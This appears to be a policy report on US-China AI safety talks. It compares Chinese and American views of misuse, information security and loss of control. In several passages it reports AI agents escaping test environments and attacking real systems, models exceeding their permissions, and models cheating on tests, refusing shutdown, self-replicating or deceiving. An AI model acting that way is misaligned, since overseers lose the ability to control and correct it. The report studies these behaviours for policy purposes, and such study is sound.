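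The first threat is to political security. Chen warned that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio), AI-written posts and networks of automated accounts to spread rumours and set people against one another, cheaply and in bulk. He called this "cognitive warfare" (an attempt to change what a population believes). In his view, it directly threatens political security and China's institutional and ideological security, which are roughly the system through which the Party governs and the beliefs that justify it. The problem is not small, since more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026.

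Cyberattacks come second. Chen cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that attackers can now find and exploit software flaws on an industrial scale. He wrote that some states and organisations can already automate complicated intrusions, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. The week before, a team in California had demonstrated something similar with a hacking tool that could take over millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most popular messaging service.

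This risk is closest to what American officials feared after Mythos. The two governments agree on the danger but disagree about who is likely to cause it, which matters a great deal in drafting a commitment. Chen's examples were American models and his suspects included states, while Bessent's suspects in May were non-state actors.

The third risk is espionage. Chen said that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information, and that careless Chinese users help them by typing sensitive material into foreign AI products. The Moonshot affair, if Anthropic described it correctly, is an especially bad case, because the users apparently didn't know where their questions were going. Chen also mentioned open-source agent tools, such as the one Chinese users call "the lobster", which can let outsiders control a computer remotely.

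Fourth, Chen complained about technology controls. He wrote that certain countries use their advantages in chips and models to blacklist companies, restrict exports, monopolise standards and build closed systems in the name of national security. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026) interprets this as criticism of the United States, which Chen did not name. The policy Washington relies on for its own safety is therefore one of the six dangers on Chen's list, and the wording of a joint statement will not resolve that conflict.

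The remaining two concern society and war. AI can magnify prejudice, its decisions can be hard to explain, and it may be unclear who is responsible when an automated system makes a mistake. Chen added that the law often lags behind. On war, he cited the American and Israeli conflict with Iran, in which AI helped identify targets and support decisions, and concluded that whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield.

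All of the six risks except the risk to society come at least partly from foreign governments or other foreign adversaries. This makes the article a poor source for an anchor, because most of what Chen feared is something one side might do to the other, and so fails the second test.

He listed the leadership of the Party first among his remedies, including its control of the internet and data, United Daily News reported. Next came coordination between departments and a platform for monitoring AI risks, then more research into chips and other core technologies, and finally international cooperation. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, concluded in Infobae that Beijing would never trade political security or control over its data for an international safety agreement. That seems right, but it leaves room for agreements that involve neither. China accepted an incident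 channel less than two weeks after the article appeared.

### Did Chen warn about runaway AI?

Press accounts of the article disagree about what Chen fears. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had warned that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Communist Party control, and that the warning had caught the Trump administration's attention. Bloomberg reported that he worried about hostile use and saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry. Kuo, in Infobae, contrasted him with the Americans who worry about AI escaping human control.

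The Chinese text of the six risks supports Bloomberg and Kuo. None of the six is loss of control, usually 失控 (*shikong*) in Chinese. Chen came closest to it when he discussed automated decisions and "black box" algorithms, but he was worried about bias and who takes the blame. His warning about agents concerned outsiders taking them over. The phrase in the Los Angeles Times would fit if "runaway" meant only that capabilities were growing very fast, but most American readers would not take it that way.

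One American official told the newspaper that Chen's assessment accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. If officials in Washington believe that China's intelligence chief fears uncontrollable machines, they may arrive at the talks expecting an ally on that subject and find a ministry mainly concerned about American spies. The official may still be right about Chinese leaders' private views, but the six risks are not evidence of them.

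Chen's silence on the point is also weaker evidence than it looks, because his ministry's job includes catching spies and its list of dangers would likely include them in any case.

### Human control in official Chinese statements

Other Chinese officials have been much more explicit. On 1 September, twelve days before Chen's article appeared, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference. In the second category, she warned of an "extreme" risk of loss of control, using the word *shikong*. The news site Jiemian reported in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) that she cited recent cases in which agents had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems.

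Wang's other categories were the unreliability of the technology, the spread of agents with too much access, misuse, and foreign "technological hegemony". Under misuse she mentioned illegal content, easier entry into sensitive biological research, and lost jobs. Only hegemony was chiefly a complaint about another government, so the two countries could discuss far more of her list than of Chen's. However, she also accused some countries of publishing false test reports to discredit foreign models, which is a problem for anyone planning joint tests.

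Xi's own statements matter more than either official's. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he stressed self-reliance and practical applications at a Politburo study session in April 2025, and wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". He also called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. China's national emergency plan also lists AI. But *anquan*, the Chinese word for what such plans protect, means both safety and security, so AI's inclusion doesn't show whether the planners had in mind an AI agent escaping human control or a foreign hacker.

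Xi went further in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua quoted him as saying that AI must always remain under human control and that measures to prevent loss of control must keep pace with the technology. He again called for early warning and emergency response, and this time he also mentioned preventing misuse. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, told the Los Angeles Times that loss of control has been appearing more often in official speeches and documents, and that China is watching incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in very closely.

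Xi spoke on 17 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible for the break-in, according to its later technical report. The break-in therefore doesn't explain why the concern was in Xi's speech, although it became the summer's most famous example of it. The incidents clearly did influence Wang's remarks in September.

All this can be read cynically. American companies caused the worst incidents, so a Chinese official who deplores those incidents is also criticising a competitor. Chinese diplomats have also been inconsistent. In the same month as Wang's warning, the foreign ministry responded to the American debate about AI safety by accusing Washington of "fearmongering". According to the summary in ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), Xi's appeal for human control came with an appeal to oppose "overstretching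 the national security concept", which is a standard Chinese complaint about export controls.

Technical work is harder to dismiss in this way. Hu Naying is a deputy department head at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In *AI越界警示* (2026), an article for Xinhua's daily newspaper, Hu reported that the institute had tried to reproduce the behaviour behind the recent incidents. Under certain test conditions, some leading models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. Hu wrote that the incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control, and that some tests switched off the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. Hu still wanted independent tests before release, better reporting of incidents, and joint evaluations with other countries.

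China's concern about runaway AI is probably real, since the government would have little reason to have its own researchers test for it if it regarded the risk as an American fantasy. But the concern is recent and still less developed than the concern about foreign enemies. China's official position on misuse by non-state actors is older. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in the copy on the security site Secrss, called on countries to prevent terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs from abusing AI. Both governments fear such misuse, but the initiative also raised a fear that divides them when it opposed using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion in other countries.

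### Does China want general intelligence?

Whether these fears could support a limit on the most advanced systems depends partly on whether China is trying to build them. American companies openly pursue *artificial general intelligence*, which usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. Chinese leaders talk more about putting existing AI to use.

One reading is that Chinese leaders mean what they say about AI. The government's "AI Plus" programme, as Cowhig describes it, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Xi stressed applications at the Politburo session in 2025 and also in Shanghai. If the government is concentrating on applications, a limit on frontier systems would hinder China little. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chinese diplomats use the same facts to argue that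 the United States is driving the most dangerous advances.

The other reading is that China stresses applications because it is behind, and would build general intelligence if it could. American officials regard the copying of American models as evidence for this. Some Chinese evidence also supports this reading. AI Plus includes automated research and development, which is close to how American companies hope to reach general intelligence. Chen wanted a leap in China's overall AI capabilities. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said in September 2025 that the company was aiming for artificial superintelligence, which goes beyond general intelligence.

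This evidence does not settle the question. A company that only wanted to sell a good chatbot would also have reason to copy the best one, so distillation shows little more than that Chinese developers want competitive models. The government may not share Alibaba's ambitions. The two readings could also both be true, since a government can put most of its money into applications while letting its companies try to build general intelligence.

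People disagree more sharply about how being behind affects China's willingness to negotiate. Chan thinks Beijing has become more open to an agreement as it appears to fall behind. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubts this. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Party would certainly dislike an uncontrollable AI undermining its rule, but that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees this as a matter for international negotiation, particularly from a position of disadvantage. A government in that position could deal with the danger by controlling AI at home while continuing to catch up.

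Chan's view explains the autumn's events better, because China did agree to talks and a channel. Remler's view hasn't been properly tested. Neither measure stops China from catching up, so Beijing could accept both even if he is right. Beijing's response to a proposal to cap the training of advanced models would show which of them understands it better, but nobody has proposed a cap in the official talks.

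### How the two governments rank four concerns

An AI agreement would normally cover four dangers, which don't include Washington's greatest fear, losing its lead, or Beijing's complaint about technology controls. In Chinese and Russian diplomatic use, *information security* means protecting both networks and the content they carry, while American officials usually speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of networks. In the ranking below, attacks by one state's hackers on the other count as information security. Catastrophic misuse covers terrorists and criminals using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

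The first and last entries in the American column are fairly certain. The last two in the Chinese column could easily be swapped, because Chinese officials have spoken about loss of control more urgently lately but committed to fighting misuse by terrorists earlier.

| Concern | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | **2nd**, limited mostly to networks and models. Officials allege that Chinese entities steal and copy American models. | **1st**. It covers the first three of Chen's six risks: hostile content, cyberattacks and espionage. |
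| Content governance | **4th**. It does not feature in Bessent's public plans for the dialogue. | **2nd**. Chen's first remedy is Party leadership, including control of the internet and data; Wang lists illegal content as a risk. |
| Catastrophic misuse | **1st**. Mythos made officials willing to talk, and Bessent proposed in May to keep powerful models from non-state actors. | **4th**. The 2023 initiative names terrorists and criminal gangs; Wang mentions biology only briefly. |
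| Loss of control | **3rd**. Bessent named uncontrollable agents as a possible subject in September, but Trump called concern about AI dangers a "hoax". | **3rd**. Xi and Wang both warn of it, and a state institute tests for it, but it is not among Chen's six risks. |

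## Do the two countries mean the same thing by misuse?

The two countries only partly agree on what misuse means. Officials in both would call it misuse if a terrorist got a chatbot's help with a chemical weapon. Chinese officials also use the word for illegal content, which can include political speech that American law usually protects. A joint promise to "prevent the misuse of AI" would therefore cover more in China than in the United States, and either government could later accuse the other of breaking it.

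Evaluators in the two countries have also tested for the same dangers in different ways, so a Chinese and an American laboratory could each test one model for chemical risk in good faith and reach opposite results.

### A comparison of 44 documents

The most systematic comparison is by Siddiqui and colleagues. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and coded 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or form of governance each one discussed. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own public.

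They then graded the overlap on each topic as strong if nearly all the material showed a common understanding, moderate if the two sides agreed on some points and clearly differed on others, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

| Risk | Overlap | Where the two sides agreed or differed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency for users | Strong | Both want users to have information about a system and its results. China already required this of recommendation algorithms in 2021. |
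| Reliability | Strong | Both mean that a system performs as required. A Chinese standard adds specific tests. |
| Dangerous capabilities | Moderate | Close on chemical and biological weapons, less so on cyberattacks, far apart on persuasion and autonomy. |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate | Both want to prevent the theft of models. Chinese documents say more about flaws in the software and computers behind AI. |
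| Privacy | Weak | American documents put more weight on technology that protects personal data. |

The two strong results concern ordinary product quality, which matters for selling software but has little to do with terrorists or AI agents that escape human control. The privacy result may be too pessimistic, because the study covered mainly documents about AI and left out China's general law on personal information.

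The category of dangerous capabilities runs from nerve agents to software that copies itself, so its single grade hides large differences. The two countries' documents matched most closely on chemical and biological weapons. American documents mentioned these weapons more often, but both sides treated them as a danger. Siddiqui and colleagues do not explain why this topic matched best. The most likely reason is that both countries had joined the treaties banning these weapons by 1997. Chinese regulators could add the weapons to an existing list of illegal content without adopting a new theory of AI risk.

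Autonomy had no obvious place on such a list. The researchers found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that replicate themselves or evade human oversight, but far more in the American ones. The choice of documents probably explains part of the gap. The three American company documents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were trying to build more autonomous systems and had begun to report tests for these dangers. The 13 Chinese company documents included white papers on how to apply existing regulations, which dealt mostly with services already on the market.

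Officials in both countries worried that AI could write malicious code for cyberattacks. But an American order restricting investment abroad, aimed mainly at China, also treated better cyber capabilities in "countries of concern" as a danger in themselves. Both sides also fear persuasion, but American companies have treated it as a dangerous capability of models, and OpenAI listed it among those to test for. Chinese documents rarely did the same. Chinese regulators have treated persuasion as part of managing public opinion, and have long singled out algorithms that can sway that opinion or mobilise people.

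Two limits affect how far a negotiator should rely on the study. Two of its authors graded each topic independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate inter-coder reliability, a standard measure of how often people grading the same material separately agree. An outsider therefore can't tell how much the grades depended on who was reading. The two countries' documents also come from different mixes of sources. Companies wrote almost half of the Chinese passages, while 161 of the 189 American ones came from the executive branch.

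Many of those came from Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, so the findings on bias are probably out of date. The findings on weapons are less dated, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still treated chemical, biological and cyber risks from advanced models as national security risks.

### One chemistry question, two scores

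The study also found a difference in how evaluators classify danger. In 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that later tested models for runaway behaviour, checked models for more than 20 kinds of problem. It classed hazardous chemicals under "content security" as a violation of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order treated the same danger as a question of how much a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond what the attacker could find on the internet.

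Suppose someone asks a model how to make a poisonous gas from chemicals sold in shops, and the model answers correctly. An evaluator checking content compares the answer with a list of things a model must not produce. The list includes instructions for making poison gas, so the model fails, though it would have passed if it had refused to answer.

An evaluator measuring added ability needs a comparison. Suppose 20 volunteers with no training in chemistry try to write a workable plan using only a search engine, and another 20 use the search engine and the model. If four succeed in the first group and five in the second, the model has added almost nothing, probably because the recipe is easy to find, and the evaluator records a low risk. If fifteen succeed in the second group instead, the risk is high. The model gets a failing content score in both cases.

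The two methods can also disagree the other way round. This time the attacker describes his reaction without naming the gas and asks why it yields less than he expected. The question looks like homework, so an evaluator checking content may find nothing forbidden and pass the model. But a beginner may struggle to get this kind of help from a search engine, so the model's answer could produce a large difference between the two groups.

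Measuring how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm comes closer to what both governments fear, but it is slow and expensive, and for the worst weapons it involves state secrets. A content test can run thousands of questions automatically, and two rivals could exchange the results without revealing much. Any early exchange of test results would therefore probably consist of refusal rates. American officials should not take a high refusal rate as proof that a model would be little help to a terrorist, and Chinese officials should not assume that an American laboratory is careless because its model answers a question from a school textbook.

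### What Chinese frameworks say now

Chinese thinking has changed considerably since the researchers collected their documents. The change is easiest to follow in the work of TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China that writes many of the country's technical rules on AI. The committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard for generative AI, dropped the mention from a later draft, and restored it in its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), developers were to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training.

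TC260 went further in version 2.0 of its framework, published in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its warning that extremists and terrorists could acquire weapons knowledge through models that look up outside information while composing an answer. The committee also acknowledged for the first time that criminals could use open-weight models to train malicious ones, though it proposed little more than better assessment of inherited flaws. On runaway systems, it wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said in China Daily that a new principle in the framework was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

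The official English version describes the spread of weapons knowledge as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities." Here people lose control of information and a terrorist uses it to cause harm, which is misuse in the ordinary sense. An American negotiator who searched the text for "loss of control" could easily mistake this for Chinese concern about runaway AI.

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, ten days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says only that the committee updated its list of risks and its remedies. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews, describes the contents. The new version covers the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss and treats AI agents as a separate category. Each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs,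 and a person would have to approve its high-risk actions. The committee also examined cases in which models had cheated on tests or refused to shut down.

The same list includes illegal content that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and even foreign export controls, which the committee counts among AI's inherent safety risks because they cut off supplies. The framework plainly covers both technology escaping human control and technology escaping the order of state and society, so the Korean author oversimplifies in concluding that Americans worry about the first and China about the second. But that distinction does explain why Chen Yixin could put political security at the top of his list the day before without contradicting the regulator.

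The day after the release, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry cited the framework while calling for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported. He also promised to prevent the "abuse and misuse" of AI, but did not define either term.

These frameworks are guidance, and China's binding rules give a different impression. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of binding AI regulation in China. Of the standards that followed the first framework, those on labelling AI-generated content were among the earliest to take effect. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI, noted that the country's first national standards on AI security, issued in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than dangers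 from the most advanced models. According to a later issue, subsequent guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentioned those dangers only briefly, and a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law created no legal duties.

TC260's 90-page study of agents was also mostly practical. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* lists data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems among the study's main subjects, along with some measures to limit an agent's autonomy and intervene when it misbehaves.

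This gap matters for an agreement. The rules China imposes on its own companies suggest it still cares more about content than about weapons or runaway agents. But Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn guidance into binding standards faster than American officials do, so the gap may narrow.

### Chinese researchers and the American method

Outside government, Chinese specialists already use categories that an American laboratory would recognise. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since issued a second version. The framework is a voluntary guide for developers, separate from TC260's similarly named framework. It sets "red lines", or outcomes that nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", or early signs that a developer needs stronger safeguards. The red lines cover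 cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

The laboratory has also tested models against these lines, and almost none of the testing resembles a search for forbidden words. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers biological and chemical risks, which Concordia AI evaluated, as well as dangers such as self-replication and deception. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds 17 difficult scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks.

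A newer document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the American method. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models that signed the company pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit under its earlier name, Zhipu. The framework advises developers to measure "marginal risk", the danger a new model adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. It treats the added risk as minimal if a model only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The test involving 20 volunteers with a search engine relied on the same reasoning.

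They also advise testing what an attacker could get out of a model after removing its safeguards. Retraining an open-weight model on a small number of harmful examples may be enough to stop it refusing harmful requests, so a refusal rate measured before release is weak evidence of how the versions that circulate afterwards will behave. A developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, because nobody can recall it later.

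Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their analysis of open-weight release because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights increases that risk. This is debatable, because someone who downloads a model can also remove the monitoring around it. They treat disinformation and deepfakes as misuse, and worry that people can strip the labels from AI-generated content. An American company would probably share the worry about deepfake fraud, but would be less willing to help a government trace who made a satirical video.

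It is unclear how far this work reflects the Chinese government's views. Two private organisations wrote the open-weight framework, and no regulator has adopted it. But the ideas do circulate in official settings. According to AI Safety in China, the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, hosted a report in which about 40 Chinese and foreign experts named AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks. At the least, an American delegation that wanted to discuss added ability would find Chinese specialists who already know how to measure it.

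### Information security at the United Nations

American and Chinese diplomats have argued for years over whether information security should cover content as well as networks. Russia introduced the first UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in 1998. In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct under which governments would curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines another country's political and social stability. Western governments saw the code as international approval for censorship, and they did not support a revised version in 2015 either.

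Diplomats made more progress when they left content out and dealt only with networks. Also in 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online, such as not damaging one another's critical infrastructure. The agreement did not end the dispute. A later group could not agree on a report in 2017, and the next year the General Assembly set up two competing forums, one proposed by Washington and one by Moscow.

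The United States also pays attention to political content. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for testing whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. A Chinese official could see this as the same concern with hostile information that Americans object to in Beijing. But China wants governments to suppress such material, while the American tests only expose it, so a joint rule on political content would be hard to write.

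### Who has signed the cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime shows how content can enter even a treaty about crime. Tech Policy Press' *Dispatch from Hanoi* dates Russia's proposal to 2017, when Russia circulated a draft. SC Media's *US absence from UN cybercrime treaty praised by groups over privacy abuse* dates it to 2019, when the General Assembly voted to begin drafting, and names China among the early supporters. The United States already belonged to the Budapest Convention of 2001, a cybercrime treaty that most Western democracies have joined but China has not. The General Assembly adopted the new convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

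China, Russia, Britain, France, Australia and the European Union signed the UN convention against cybercrime in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, the first day of the signing ceremony. Germany and Canada followed in the summer of 2026. By 1 September 2026 the convention had 81 signatories, counting the European Union, according to *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States, Japan, India, South Korea and New Zealand had not signed. After the Hanoi ceremony, a State Department spokesperson told The Record that Washington "continues to review the treaty".

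Signatories have few obligations so far because the convention is not yet in force. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to the United Nations treaty collection, and the Dutch database lists only three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

Most of the crimes listed in the treaty are uncontroversial. They include online fraud, child sexual abuse and the sharing of intimate images without consent (TechCentral.ie, *UN member states sign cybercrime agreement despite industry, activist opposition*, 2025). An early Russian draft also included extremism and incitement to subversion, but the final text omits them, as the countries that favoured a narrow treaty wanted.

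The dispute moved to the rules on evidence. Members must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which the treaty defines as one with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. Inciting subversion of state power is such a crime in China, so Beijing could ask another member for a dissident's messages. The other government could refuse if it had good reason to think the request was meant to punish someone for political opinions. Supporters consider this protection enough, but critics doubt that every government will use it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the treaty could help authoritarian governments spread their ideas about state control of the internet, according to Malwarebytes' *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention*.

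Britain and France have signed a cybercrime treaty with China, which shows that a democracy can accept one despite this risk. The United States has not done so far, and it would have the same objection to an AI agreement that required the two governments to hand over evidence about suspects. An agreement that only required each government to keep dangerous models away from certain groups would avoid that objection.

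### The Tsinghua agenda

In January 2024, four months before the Geneva talks, Tsinghua University researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng proposed an agenda for the US-China AI dialogue. In their article, translated in CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, they expected little from military subjects beyond voluntary openness and crisis communication. They argued that strategic weapons are too sensitive, AI is too widespread, and inspections are too difficult. They thought more was possible in what Chinese scholars call non-traditional security, which includes crime, terrorism and social problems caused by technology.

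They held that the two governments ought to address runaway AI because the public was worried about it, but wrote that the idea of superintelligence wiping out humanity had "a certain color of science fiction". Americans reported meeting a similar attitude in Geneva. TC260's later frameworks and Xi's speeches suggest that this attitude has since become less influential in Beijing.

Washington could easily accept some of their proposals. They wanted each side to explain how it governs AI at home, and Bessent now expects to exchange practices for testing models. They also wanted to compare methods and standards for identifying AI-generated video and text. Siddiqui and colleagues likewise recommended that industry groups bring Chinese companies into work on tracing where digital content comes from. An American negotiator could agree to a common technical label for AI-generated images, as long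 as the agreement did not specify what governments may do to the people who made them.

Both governments can accept some joint work against crime and terrorism. Both would like to stop scams that use cloned voices, for instance, or an extremist who wants help with a pathogen. *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wrote that a non-state actor with an AI-designed biological weapon could threaten both countries with catastrophe, but thought China unlikely to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) recommends government talks on non-state actors. It excluded subjects that were too sensitive, which may be why its advice doesn't cover political content.

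But Wang and Zhu gave the purpose of this joint work as protecting "political stability and public safety", and the United States could agree only to the second half. The word "terrorism" is also a problem. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists, saying there was no credible evidence that it still existed. China regards the group as a continuing threat and often invokes terrorism to justify its repression in Xinjiang. A promise to deny AI to terrorists would need either an agreed list of groups or a definition based on what people do.

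The United States is very unlikely to agree to their request that governments stop "misusing" export controls, which it tightened again in November 2026. It is also unlikely to accept their suggestion of basing joint principles on China's Global AI Governance Initiative, although it could take individual sentences from the initiative, such as the one on terrorists and criminal gangs.

A joint text would be safer if, instead of using the word "misuse", it named particular acts, such as helping someone outside government make a chemical or biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Chinese officials have already named terrorists, criminal gangs and weapons knowledge in their own documents, so they would have to accept little that is new. Beijing would keep its domestic rules on political content, which don't need American consent.

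## Can loss of control support an agreement?

An agreement about loss of control would avoid most of the argument over political content, because neither government wants an AI system that obeys nobody. The shared fear is already strong enough to support talks and warnings, and it could probably support similar rules for AI agents in both countries. It can't yet support limits on the most advanced systems, because the two governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and each suspects it would have to give up more than the other to prevent one.

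### Why it looks like common ground

A government that fears cyberattacks usually wants to keep the ability to carry them out, which makes it hard to reach an agreement with it against them. Nobody has the same interest in a system that has escaped human control, because its makers could not aim it at a rival's power grid or keep it away from their own.

The Chinese political system gives Beijing another reason to worry about loss of control. The Communist Party insists on controlling the army, the press and the largest companies, and an AI system outside its operators' control would also be outside the Party's. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Tsinghua's Sun includes loss of control among the technical risks both countries face and suggests that the two could come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors.

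Some Americans have taken this argument to China. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe six days they spent in Shanghai and Beijing that April, talking to researchers, officials and people from industry about loss of control. Kelly, a former FBI agent and National Security Council staff member, presented a method for spotting early signs of loss of control that borrows from how intelligence agencies watch for a coming crisis. They came home convinced there was a basis for structured talks. They say little about what their Chinese counterparts told them, so their account is better evidence of American interest than of Chinese agreement.

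Scientists from the two countries have already agreed on a good deal. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Track 2 series that drew red lines in Beijing, began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Participants there recommended that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Beijing statement followed in March 2024 with five red lines. No AI system should:

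- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

The red line on weapons is about misuse, so even scientists who worry a great deal about runaway AI did not treat misuse as a separate subject. In Venice that September, the group asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. In July 2025, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus", which again called for red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*.

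These scientists have some access to people in power. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and prominent voice on AI risk, met Chinese officials privately during the 2025 conference. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned there that self-improving AI systems could lead to loss of control. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) counts the dialogues among the research links that survived when cooperation between the governments broke down. However, the dialogues' statements are not binding, which makes it easier for them to survive bad relations.

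The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank close to the state, made a similar case in an essay published on 13 May 2026, the day Trump arrived in Beijing. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay. It warns that loss of control over AI could cause security problems in nuclear, biological, information, financial and social affairs, and cites Mythos as a sign of how quickly the risks are growing. The essay argues that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and influence to lead other countries towards effective rules.

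CICIR doesn't speak for the government, but foreign scholars widely regard it as affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. Its essay adds to the evidence that people in or around the ministry take some interest in loss of control, even though Chen Yixin left it off his list of six risks four months later. The argument also has an obvious appeal for Beijing because it presents China as one of two equal powers on whom everyone else depends.

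In September 2024, Chinese regulators wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A year later they added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. But DigiChina's analysts were unsure whether Chinese leaders share foreign safety researchers' worry about *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. A leader who calls for human control could be thinking mainly of careless companies and weak supervision.

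### Why shared fear may not be enough

In Geneva, Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic problem, and some people in Chinese industry still see it as mostly an American one. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up so they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. If a danger appears only in the most advanced systems, a lagging country may conclude that it has time to catch up first.

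Chinese officials are also fairly confident that they can manage the danger themselves. In *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, Brian Tse of Concordia AI says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Chinese policymakers generally expect regulation, technical standards and state oversight to contain AI. The Party's attachment to control makes a runaway system frightening, but it also encourages officials to think that a well-supervised industry won't produce one.

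Limits on AI development are harder to agree on because the country that is behind may see them as a trap. If both countries stopped improving their models tomorrow, the United States would stay ahead. Dario Amodei proposed slowing down in the same September essay in which he defended the chip restrictions. The Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. China Daily compared the American companies to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing who was invited. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. A writer for China-US Focus makes the same point about earlier efforts and adds that shared worries, including loss of control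 in military AI, have rarely led to practical cooperation.

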